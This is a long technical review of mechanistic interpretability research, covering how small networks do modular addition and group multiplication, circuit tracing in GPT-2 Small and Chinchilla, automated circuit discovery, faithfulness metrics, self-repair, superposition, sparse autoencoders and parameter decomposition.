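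McCracken and colleagues relate the network's method to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder allows several numbers, but only 10 fits both. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, but the circles can play a similar role. A neuron responds to answers that are close together on its circle but far apart on other circles, so several circles together leave only the right answer. McCracken and colleagues also found that neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention look alike once the inputs are renumbered so that every circle has frequency 1.

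This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four random frequencies are enough for a lead of 0.4 at least half the time. Four is within the range of three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this trend in trained networks.

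The shared description leaves out whether the network multiplies or averages. To work out which pairs a network is most likely to get wrong, a researcher still needs to know whether it uses the clock or the pizza.

Circles also appear in large language models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Feucht and colleagues' (2026) finding that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same circular mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. Its circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The model uses them even for months, where a period of 12 would seem more natural. The small networks were a good guide to the kind of representation to look for, but not to its details.

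### The dispute over permutations

Modular addition is one example of combining the members of a group. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into another member of the set and each has an inverse that undoes it. The rotations of a circle by multiples of 1/113 of a turn form a group. The 120 ways of reordering five objects, called permutations, also form a group, but the result of combining two permutations can depend on which is applied first. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one layer of neurons to combine two members of a group, and studied permutations of five objects most closely.

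They proposed an algorithm that includes the clock as a special case. It uses a representation, which here means a rule that gives each member g of the group a matrix ρ(g), such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the correct answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For rotations, the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score.

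The evidence resembled that for modular addition. Just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and removing the rest did not hurt performance. Chughtai and colleagues also recovered the matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the neurons' activations. They concluded that all their networks used this algorithm, though with different representations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except for the simplest representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They noticed that the input to almost every neuron takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A subgroup is a smaller group within the group, and its cosets divide the whole group into parts of equal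 size. For example, one coset contains all permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1.

A neuron can check whether the combined permutation belongs to this coset. The first permutation moves the object from place 5 to some place j. The second moves the object in some place j′ to place 1. If j and j′ are the same, the combined permutation moves the object from 5 to 1. The network assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places, adds the value for j′ and subtracts the value for j. If the places match, the neuron's input is 0 and it stays inactive. If it is active, the combined permutation isn't in the coset. The neuron also stays inactive when a mismatch makes its input negative, because the ReLU turns negative inputs into 0. A second neuron with the signs reversed can detect these mismatches. There are 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place, and knowing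 which of them apply to a permutation is enough to identify it among the 120.

Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Removing the neurons that didn't fit the pattern reduced accuracy in only two networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons made no difference, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which lets one neuron detect both kinds of mismatch, cut the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the representation account doesn't predict this improvement. They say that account fitted the logits so well because the trace is correlated with the number of cosets that contain both ab and c.

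*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described real properties of the neurons but had missed how the neurons work together. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors. For permutations of four objects, one such set points to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix rearranges the corners by turning or reflecting the tetrahedron. For five objects, the simplest case has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The network has at least one neuron for every pair of vectors, so this circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. All the permutations that move a given vector to the same place form a coset, which is why the neurons' inputs are constant on cosets.

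| Account | What it got right | What it left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | Each neuron draws on a single representation | How the ReLU neurons carry out the computation |
| Stander and colleagues | The inputs to each neuron are constant on cosets | Why the neurons take the values they do, and how they combine |
| Wu and colleagues | Both properties follow from the rearranged vectors, which also show how neurons combine | About half of the networks |

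Two of the representations for five objects use matrices of the same size, but Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one far more often than the other. The new account also explains this difference. Wu and colleagues point out that the more common representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100.

To check the explanations, the researchers turned each into a proof that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right, and tested this on 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Proofs based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. Proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input, and 0% for most of the rest. They inspected the failures and found that many of those networks differed from the explanation, for example because some pairs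 of vectors had no neuron.

### Tests that a wrong explanation can pass

The coset account had passed every intervention that Stander and colleagues designed for it. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network where they knew the account could not be true, and the results again fit it. Passing the interventions was therefore only weak evidence for the account, although failing them could have refuted it.

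A good fit to the network's output can also mislead. One argument for the clock algorithm was that a sum of cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits. But when Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the logits of a pizza network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the pizza formula only 86%. A researcher who relied on this test would have named the wrong algorithm. The clock formula fitted better because each neuron also carries a weaker wave, usually at twice its main frequency, which adds to the right answer's score just where the pizza algorithm is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind but thought these had little effect on the final predictions. They still identified the pizza algorithm correctly because they tested one circle at a time, which removed the extra circles.

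The best way to test an explanation is therefore to look at a case where rival explanations predict something different. The clock and pizza explanations make different predictions about whether the score of the right answer depends on a − b, so measuring this on a single circle could decide between them. But researchers can only test an explanation against rivals they have thought of, and nobody had thought of the pizza when Nanda and colleagues published the clock.

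A proof of accuracy doesn't require a list of rival explanations. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had the properties that the two earlier teams reported, but the failed proofs revealed how many of these networks remained unexplained. However, a failed proof doesn't show that an explanation is false. Wu and colleagues had to decide for themselves how to turn the informal coset account into a proof, and they concede that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

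There may not be a single correct explanation. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. They propose instead to test whether two networks work in the same way, without first identifying the algorithm. They built 600 networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using six known algorithms. By comparing the networks' internal representations, they could distinguish networks that sort the list from networks that count its entries. If the method also works on larger models, an explanation of a small network could carry over to a large one, but the explanation of the small network would still have to be correct.

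## Finding the circuit behind one behaviour of a language model

Unlike the modular-addition networks, a language model does many tasks, and it has far too many possible inputs to test every one. Researchers therefore choose one behaviour, write many prompts that elicit it, and look for the components that produce it on those prompts. The same components may do other things on other text.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced one such behaviour in GPT-2 Small to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Later researchers have used this circuit more than any other to test their methods.

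### The indirect-object task

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure is enough: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

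This measure averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name was the more probable of the two in 99.3% of prompts. But the measure ignores every other word, and the model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The study therefore explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not how it comes to predict a name rather than some other word.

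For comparison, the researchers filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so neither Gary nor Nora is the right answer. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average output over such prompts.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component at once. If the logit difference falls, the head may have written to the logits directly, or some later head may have depended on it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It measures the effect of a sender (one head) on a receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

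1. Run the model on the original prompt and on the three-name prompt, and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the three-name prompt, hold all other heads at their original outputs, and let the MLP layers respond normally.
3. Record what the receiver would compute in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, recompute everything after it, and measure the change in the logit difference.

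Since the other heads' outputs can't change in step 2, the change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues first used the logits as the receiver. After finding the heads with the largest effect on the logits, they used those heads' inputs as the new receivers, working backwards through the model.

### How the heads pass information on

Three heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, did the most to raise the logit difference directly. At the final "to", they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it. The researchers called these heads name movers. They checked the copying by applying each head's OV matrix to a range of names. The logit for the input name was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

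The name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John" because of four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject). These attend from "to" back to the second "John", and their output changes the name movers' queries. It carries two signals, the name to avoid and the position of its first occurrence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that

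logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it indicates the other name's position. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it indicates an unrelated name and −1 if it indicates the other name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position signal has a larger effect than the name signal, so the heads mostly pass on information about a position in the sentence.

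Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads showed that the pointer comes from them. The full circuit has seven classes of heads:

| Class | Heads | Attention in the example | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" to first "John" | Mark "went" as the token after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" to first "John" | Write the position of the first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" to "went" | Write the same position |
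| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" to second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" to "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" to "Mary" | Lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Replace the name movers if these are ablated |

Induction heads normally predict the next token of a repeated sequence, but here they supply a position, so a researcher who relied on their usual description would have misjudged their role. One of the negative name movers is L10H7, whose behaviour McDougall and colleagues later explained as copy suppression.

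### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without the heads in a set K. F(C) is the average logit difference after ablating every head outside C.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C.
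- Minimality: for every head v in C, there should be some set K for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The completeness criterion detects redundant mechanisms that a circuit leaves out. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if K is that mechanism, removing K from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, while the model still works because it has the other mechanism.

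The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's, so it was 87% faithful. It also passed the minimality test, though some heads contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. When several heads have the same function, ablating one often matters only if the others are ablated too. For example, with the other three S-inhibition heads ablated, also ablating L8H10 cut the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24.

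Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit did well on random subsets and on whole classes of heads. Wang and colleagues then built up subsets one head at a time, choosing heads that made a large difference, and found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect they were explaining. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

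The researchers also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 below the model's, which made it more faithful than the full circuit, so anyone measuring only faithfulness would have chosen it. But it was the worse explanation, because tests on random subsets of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete.

The explanation leaves out the MLP layers, which the researchers kept intact in all these tests. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all of them made the wrong name more likely than the right one, with a logit difference of −1.1. The 87% score therefore measures the 26 heads together with every MLP layer.

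The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model picks whichever name is not repeated, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that somebody could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

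### Automating the search

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). A researcher supplies a graph of the model's components and connections, a set of prompts that show the behaviour, a matching set of corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

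1. Start with H, a copy of the full graph G.
2. Go through the components from the output back to the input. For each connection into a component, replace the activation that it carries with the one from the corrupted prompt. Call the resulting graph H′.
3. Remove the connection permanently if D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ, where D is the average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. Otherwise restore it.
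4. Return the connections that remain.

If the divergence is 0.050 and the threshold τ is 0.01, the rule removes a connection if doing so raises the divergence to 0.053, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.090. Each decision is based only on the latest increase, so many small increases can add up.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand in an earlier study, and the 68 covered all five types of component in that study's circuit. But ACDC failed with some settings, and in one case the result depended on the order in which it tested the connections.

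ACDC has to run the model again for every connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients. If a is an activation on the original prompt, a′ the same activation on the corrupted prompt and m the measure of behaviour, then

effect of patching ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

One calculation of the gradients gives estimates for all connections, and the researcher keeps those with the highest scores. The estimates assume that m changes linearly, and they can be badly wrong when it doesn't. If m were a², and patching moved a from 0 to 2, the gradient at 0 would give an estimate of no change, although m would rise by 4. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In this example the average gradient is 2, and multiplying it by the change in a, which is also 2, gives the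 correct answer of 4.

### How the methods compare

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared such methods on a common benchmark, with tasks that include indirect objects, arithmetic and school science questions. They score a circuit C by

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is a logit difference and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model. Since any method looks good if it may keep enough connections, the benchmark tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. One of its two measures is the average distance between f and 1 over all sizes, so lower is better:

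| Method | Model runs needed | GPT-2 Small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Llama 3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | – | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | Grows with number of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too slow |
| Attribution patching | Constant | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | About 5 times as many | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
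| Integrated gradients over activations | About 5 times as many per layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching did poorly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had tested exact patching with fewer examples because it takes so much compute, but they also point to a deeper limitation, which is that patching connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are missing together.

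The benchmark's other measure is the average of f itself, which is higher for circuits with components that help the model give the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark. The best entry by average f combined four methods by averaging their scores, and reached 2.43 on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, against 2.30 for exact patching. A circuit with a value above 1 favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, so it describes the whole mechanism poorly. Its preference is presumably stronger because it leaves out components like the negative name movers.

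Another entry discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. In several tests, its distance from 1 matched or slightly improved on the best result from other methods. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, its distance was 0.45, far worse than the 0.09 of plain attribution patching, and no method was reliably best across the tests.

*MechRL* (2026) tried to make the search reusable by training a single pruning procedure on twelve behaviours and applying it to new ones without a fresh search. Suitable prompts are still hard to get, because attribution methods need a well-matched corrupted version of each prompt. *CircuitKIT* (2026) attributes the field's reliance on the same few tasks to this difficulty. After finding a circuit's connections, researchers also have to explain what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers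 in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that people still do most of this explaining, and proposes a benchmark for AI agents that attempt it.

### The score depends on the ablation

All of these scores depend on which parts researchers remove and what they put in their place. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had originally scored 87%, with small changes to the procedure. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version that best fits the original explanation. Replacing activations with those from a single three-name prompt instead of an average lowered the scores, as did ablating heads at every token position.

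The score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before computing a percentage, or compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. Averaging the percentages also gave much higher scores on the real circuit. The scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide many prompts on which the circuit behaves quite differently from the model.

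Miller and colleagues explain part of this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a program had compiled it into the weights. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary if its activation is replaced with one from another input, since nothing changes, but essential if the activation is set to zero, since that destroys the information. Three automatic methods, including ACDC, performed perfectly on this model when judged by the circuit that replacement requires. They had appeared to fail because researchers had judged them by the circuit that zero ablation requires, even though the methods used activations from other inputs.

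Both circuits are correct answers to different questions. Averages over three-name prompts preserve the information that a name should come next, so Wang and colleagues' circuit doesn't need to supply it. A researcher who wants to include that step in the circuit needs zero ablation. This defence doesn't apply to every discrepancy, because the task doesn't determine whether to average before or after dividing.

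### Models that compensate for damage

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers took over. They had expected the behaviour to collapse. They suspected that the backups arose because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours spare capacity.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's top answer. On one prompt, for instance, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered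 it less. For ablations in the middle of the model, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

These experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text and defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was erratic. The same head might be barely compensated for on one token and overcompensated for on the next, which made the model's prediction better than before.

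Layer normalisation causes some of this compensation without any backup component. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector in the residual stream, so the model scales it down less before the unembedding, and the remaining outputs have a larger effect on the logits. If this raises a logit of 15 by 2%, it adds 0.3, as much as the self-repair in the example. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

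A search that discards components whose removal does little damage may discard important ones, because other components can compensate for the loss (self-repair). McGrath and colleagues noticed self-repair while working on this kind of automated search. The compensation is usually partial, so ablation still gives some signal, but a reliable search would have to test components in combination. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) proposes a search method that accounts for interactions between components.

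### Multiple-choice questions in a 70-billion-parameter model

GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tried the same methods on the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, which has 5,120 attention heads. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D. It chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, which is about chance. The smaller model scored 32% when the researchers used the text of the answers instead of the letters. It apparently had some of the knowledge but couldn't match an answer to its letter, so the researchers concentrated on this matching step.

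The basic tools worked without much change. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the direct contributions in favour of the right letter. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a question with a different answer, the model gave that other question's answer with most of its usual accuracy. The heads they called correct letter heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. Earlier heads move information about the right answer's text to the end of the prompt, where it shapes the queries of the correct letter heads. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small direct the name movers in much the same way.

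Working out what information these heads use was harder. The researchers could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss on ordinary questions. This is not very surprising, because there were four options, and four points always fit in three dimensions once their average is removed. The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encoded an item's place in a list, such as "second option", and tested this by changing the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the options made no difference. But with random letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the digits 1 to 4, the model did badly and the heads contributed almost nothing. The heads seem to use both list position and the letters A to D.

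Lieberum and colleagues called their findings "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". The two components with the largest direct effect had a much smaller effect when the researchers patched them and let later layers respond, possibly because of self-repair. Some heads attended to one fixed letter whatever the answer was, and most of the MLP layers favoured one or two letters. The researchers also traced only the end of the circuit and didn't investigate how Chinchilla works out which answer is right.

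## Which units to use: neurons, learned features or pieces of the weights

Researchers who trace circuits in language models mostly work with attention heads and treat each MLP layer as a single block. Studying the inside of an MLP layer requires smaller units. Neurons are the obvious choice because the network already has them, but many are polysemantic, with several apparently unrelated meanings. Since 2022 most researchers have therefore trained a second system to find units to use instead of neurons. In late 2026 several groups argued that this was unnecessary.

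### Why neurons with several meanings are hard to combine

Suppose a weight of 2 connects two neurons. If the first neuron detects wheels and the second detects cars, the weight means that wheels are evidence for cars. If each neuron has five unrelated meanings, the same weight stands for 25 connections, one for each pair of meanings. Perhaps only the connection from wheels to cars is useful, and the other 24 are side effects that do little harm or are corrected elsewhere in the network. All 25 share the one weight, so a researcher can't read them separately, and the problem grows with longer chains, since three such neurons in a row have 125 possible readings.

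*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, concludes that researchers would first have to transform the activations into a more interpretable form. How they should do this depends on why the neurons are polysemantic. In the simplest case, the features don't line up with the neurons. Two neurons could represent one feature as (0.71, 0.71) and another as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features' directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees would separate them.

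### Superposition

Superposition is a harder case, because no rotation can give every feature its own axis when there are more features than dimensions. For example, two neurons can hold three features if these point in directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the stored vector with the feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

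| Active features | Stored vector | Reading of a | Reading of b | Reading of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a, b and c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arrangement works perfectly when only one feature is active, because the ReLU removes the negative readings. Two active features interfere with each other, and all three cancel out. Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features are active together. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, 57% do.

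Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

In one experiment, x had five features of differing importance and h had two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When they were active less often, it stored four as two pairs of opposites, and when they were rarer still, it stored all five as a pentagon. Other networks arranged features as triangles or tetrahedrons.

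Most things a language model knows about are irrelevant to most text, so its features should be rare enough for superposition to benefit the model. But Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results would apply to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer's activations are a sum of a few features out of a large number, a second network might be able to recover those features. A sparse autoencoder turns the activation vector x into a longer list of feature activations f, then rebuilds x from this list:

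f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + d

Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature and has length 1. Training adjusts E, D, b and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalises active features. A higher λ gives fewer active features but larger errors. Later versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations.

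In 2023, Anthropic's researchers applied the method to the MLP layer of a one-layer language model and looked for more features than the layer had neurons. A rater scored how much sense the neurons and features made, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0 and the median feature scored 12. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron or feature. In 2024, the company extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One of them responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and when the researchers fixed this feature at a high value, the model constantly brought up the bridge. Also in 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

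### Problems with learned features

The rebuilt vector x̂ never exactly matches x, and the difference matters more than most published results suggest. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting a single state-of-the-art autoencoder into a model's residual stream usually made its predictions no better than those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, or even a hundredth. The damage looked smaller in most papers because they reported the loss on an ordinary scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0. The first rise is much worse, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last. Neel Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that converting loss into compute is hard because it requires an accurate scaling curve. Studying a circuit also requires autoencoders at several layers, which may add to the error.

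A second problem is that the penalty on active features can lead an autoencoder to merge directions that are active together. Suppose that a layer represents "animal" and "dog-like" as two directions at right angles, and that a dog activates both with a strength of 1. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on every dog. A single "dog" feature halfway between the two directions would rebuild the vector exactly with an activation of only 1.41, because the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √2. Training will therefore push the autoencoder toward the single feature, which has the smaller penalty.

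The "animal" feature then doesn't activate on dogs, even though the network still represents them as animals. Researchers call this absorption. Someone who inspects the "animal" feature will see cats, horses and fish and may never notice that dogs are missing. A related effect, feature splitting, occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, such as one for each breed of dog. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every training example and would reveal nothing general about the network. Since larger dictionaries keep reducing the loss, the method can't be used to determine how many features the network itself has.

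Learned features have also disappointed in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that these features were worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with two employees of the interpretability company Goodfire, covers similar failures in detecting hallucinations and personal information.

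There is also some doubt about whether features are directions. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that produced a different behaviour at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the features a model normally uses may not behave this way. Still, researchers can't assume that adding twice as much of a direction produces twice as much of the same effect.

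### Splitting the weights

An autoencoder describes what a layer represents, but leaves open how the weights compute it. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a complete, though small, language model. Their method, called VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

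W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Here Δ is whatever the pieces don't capture. Given an input x, one piece outputs u(v · x). It measures how much of the direction v is in x and outputs that much of the direction u. For example, if v = (1, 0), u = (0, 3) and x = (2, 5), the piece outputs (0, 6). There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

Many sums of pieces give the same matrix. To choose between them, Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms on any one input. While the pieces are in training, a second network learns to give each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The researchers then weaken the pieces by factors m:

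W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ, with g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The remainder Δ always counts as unimportant. If the importances are right, the model's predictions should hardly change, whichever permitted strengths the researchers choose.

The training objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

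| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | Changed predictions when the strengths are random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions when an optimiser picks the most damaging strengths it can find |
| Importance | Pieces that the model needs on a given token |
| Frequency | Pieces that the model needs on many tokens |
| Remainder | A large Δ |

The adversarial term matters because components can cancel each other's effects. Suppose one component adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes every supposedly unimportant component at once would discard both. Removing only one changes the result by 5, so VPD has to count both as important. The adversarial term also discourages training from splitting one general component into many narrow copies, because switching the unused copies back on would make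 the output far too large.

Two earlier versions of the method date from 2025. In Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), each component was as large as the entire model, which limited APD to toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* introduced SPD, which needs less compute. It splits each matrix separately and tests the pieces with random strengths. SPD worked on slightly larger models, was less sensitive to its settings and better at recovering mechanisms the researchers already knew. VPD adds the adversarial and frequency terms.

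### What the pieces of a small language model do

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split all 24 weight matrices other than the embedding and unembedding. Of the 38,912 pieces available in training, 9,972 were used, and an average of 205 of those mattered at any one token.

To judge how much these pieces capture, the researchers removed Δ and measured the loss. They also worked out how much of the original training compute was needed to reach the same loss.

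| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The 205 pieces per token therefore reproduce a much less trained model. Bushnaq and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder recovered only 10% of the training compute while replacing a single layer, though comparing such different models is risky. The decomposition also fails when an optimiser searches long enough for damaging strengths. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. This is far from complete robustness, although the researchers note that complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable.

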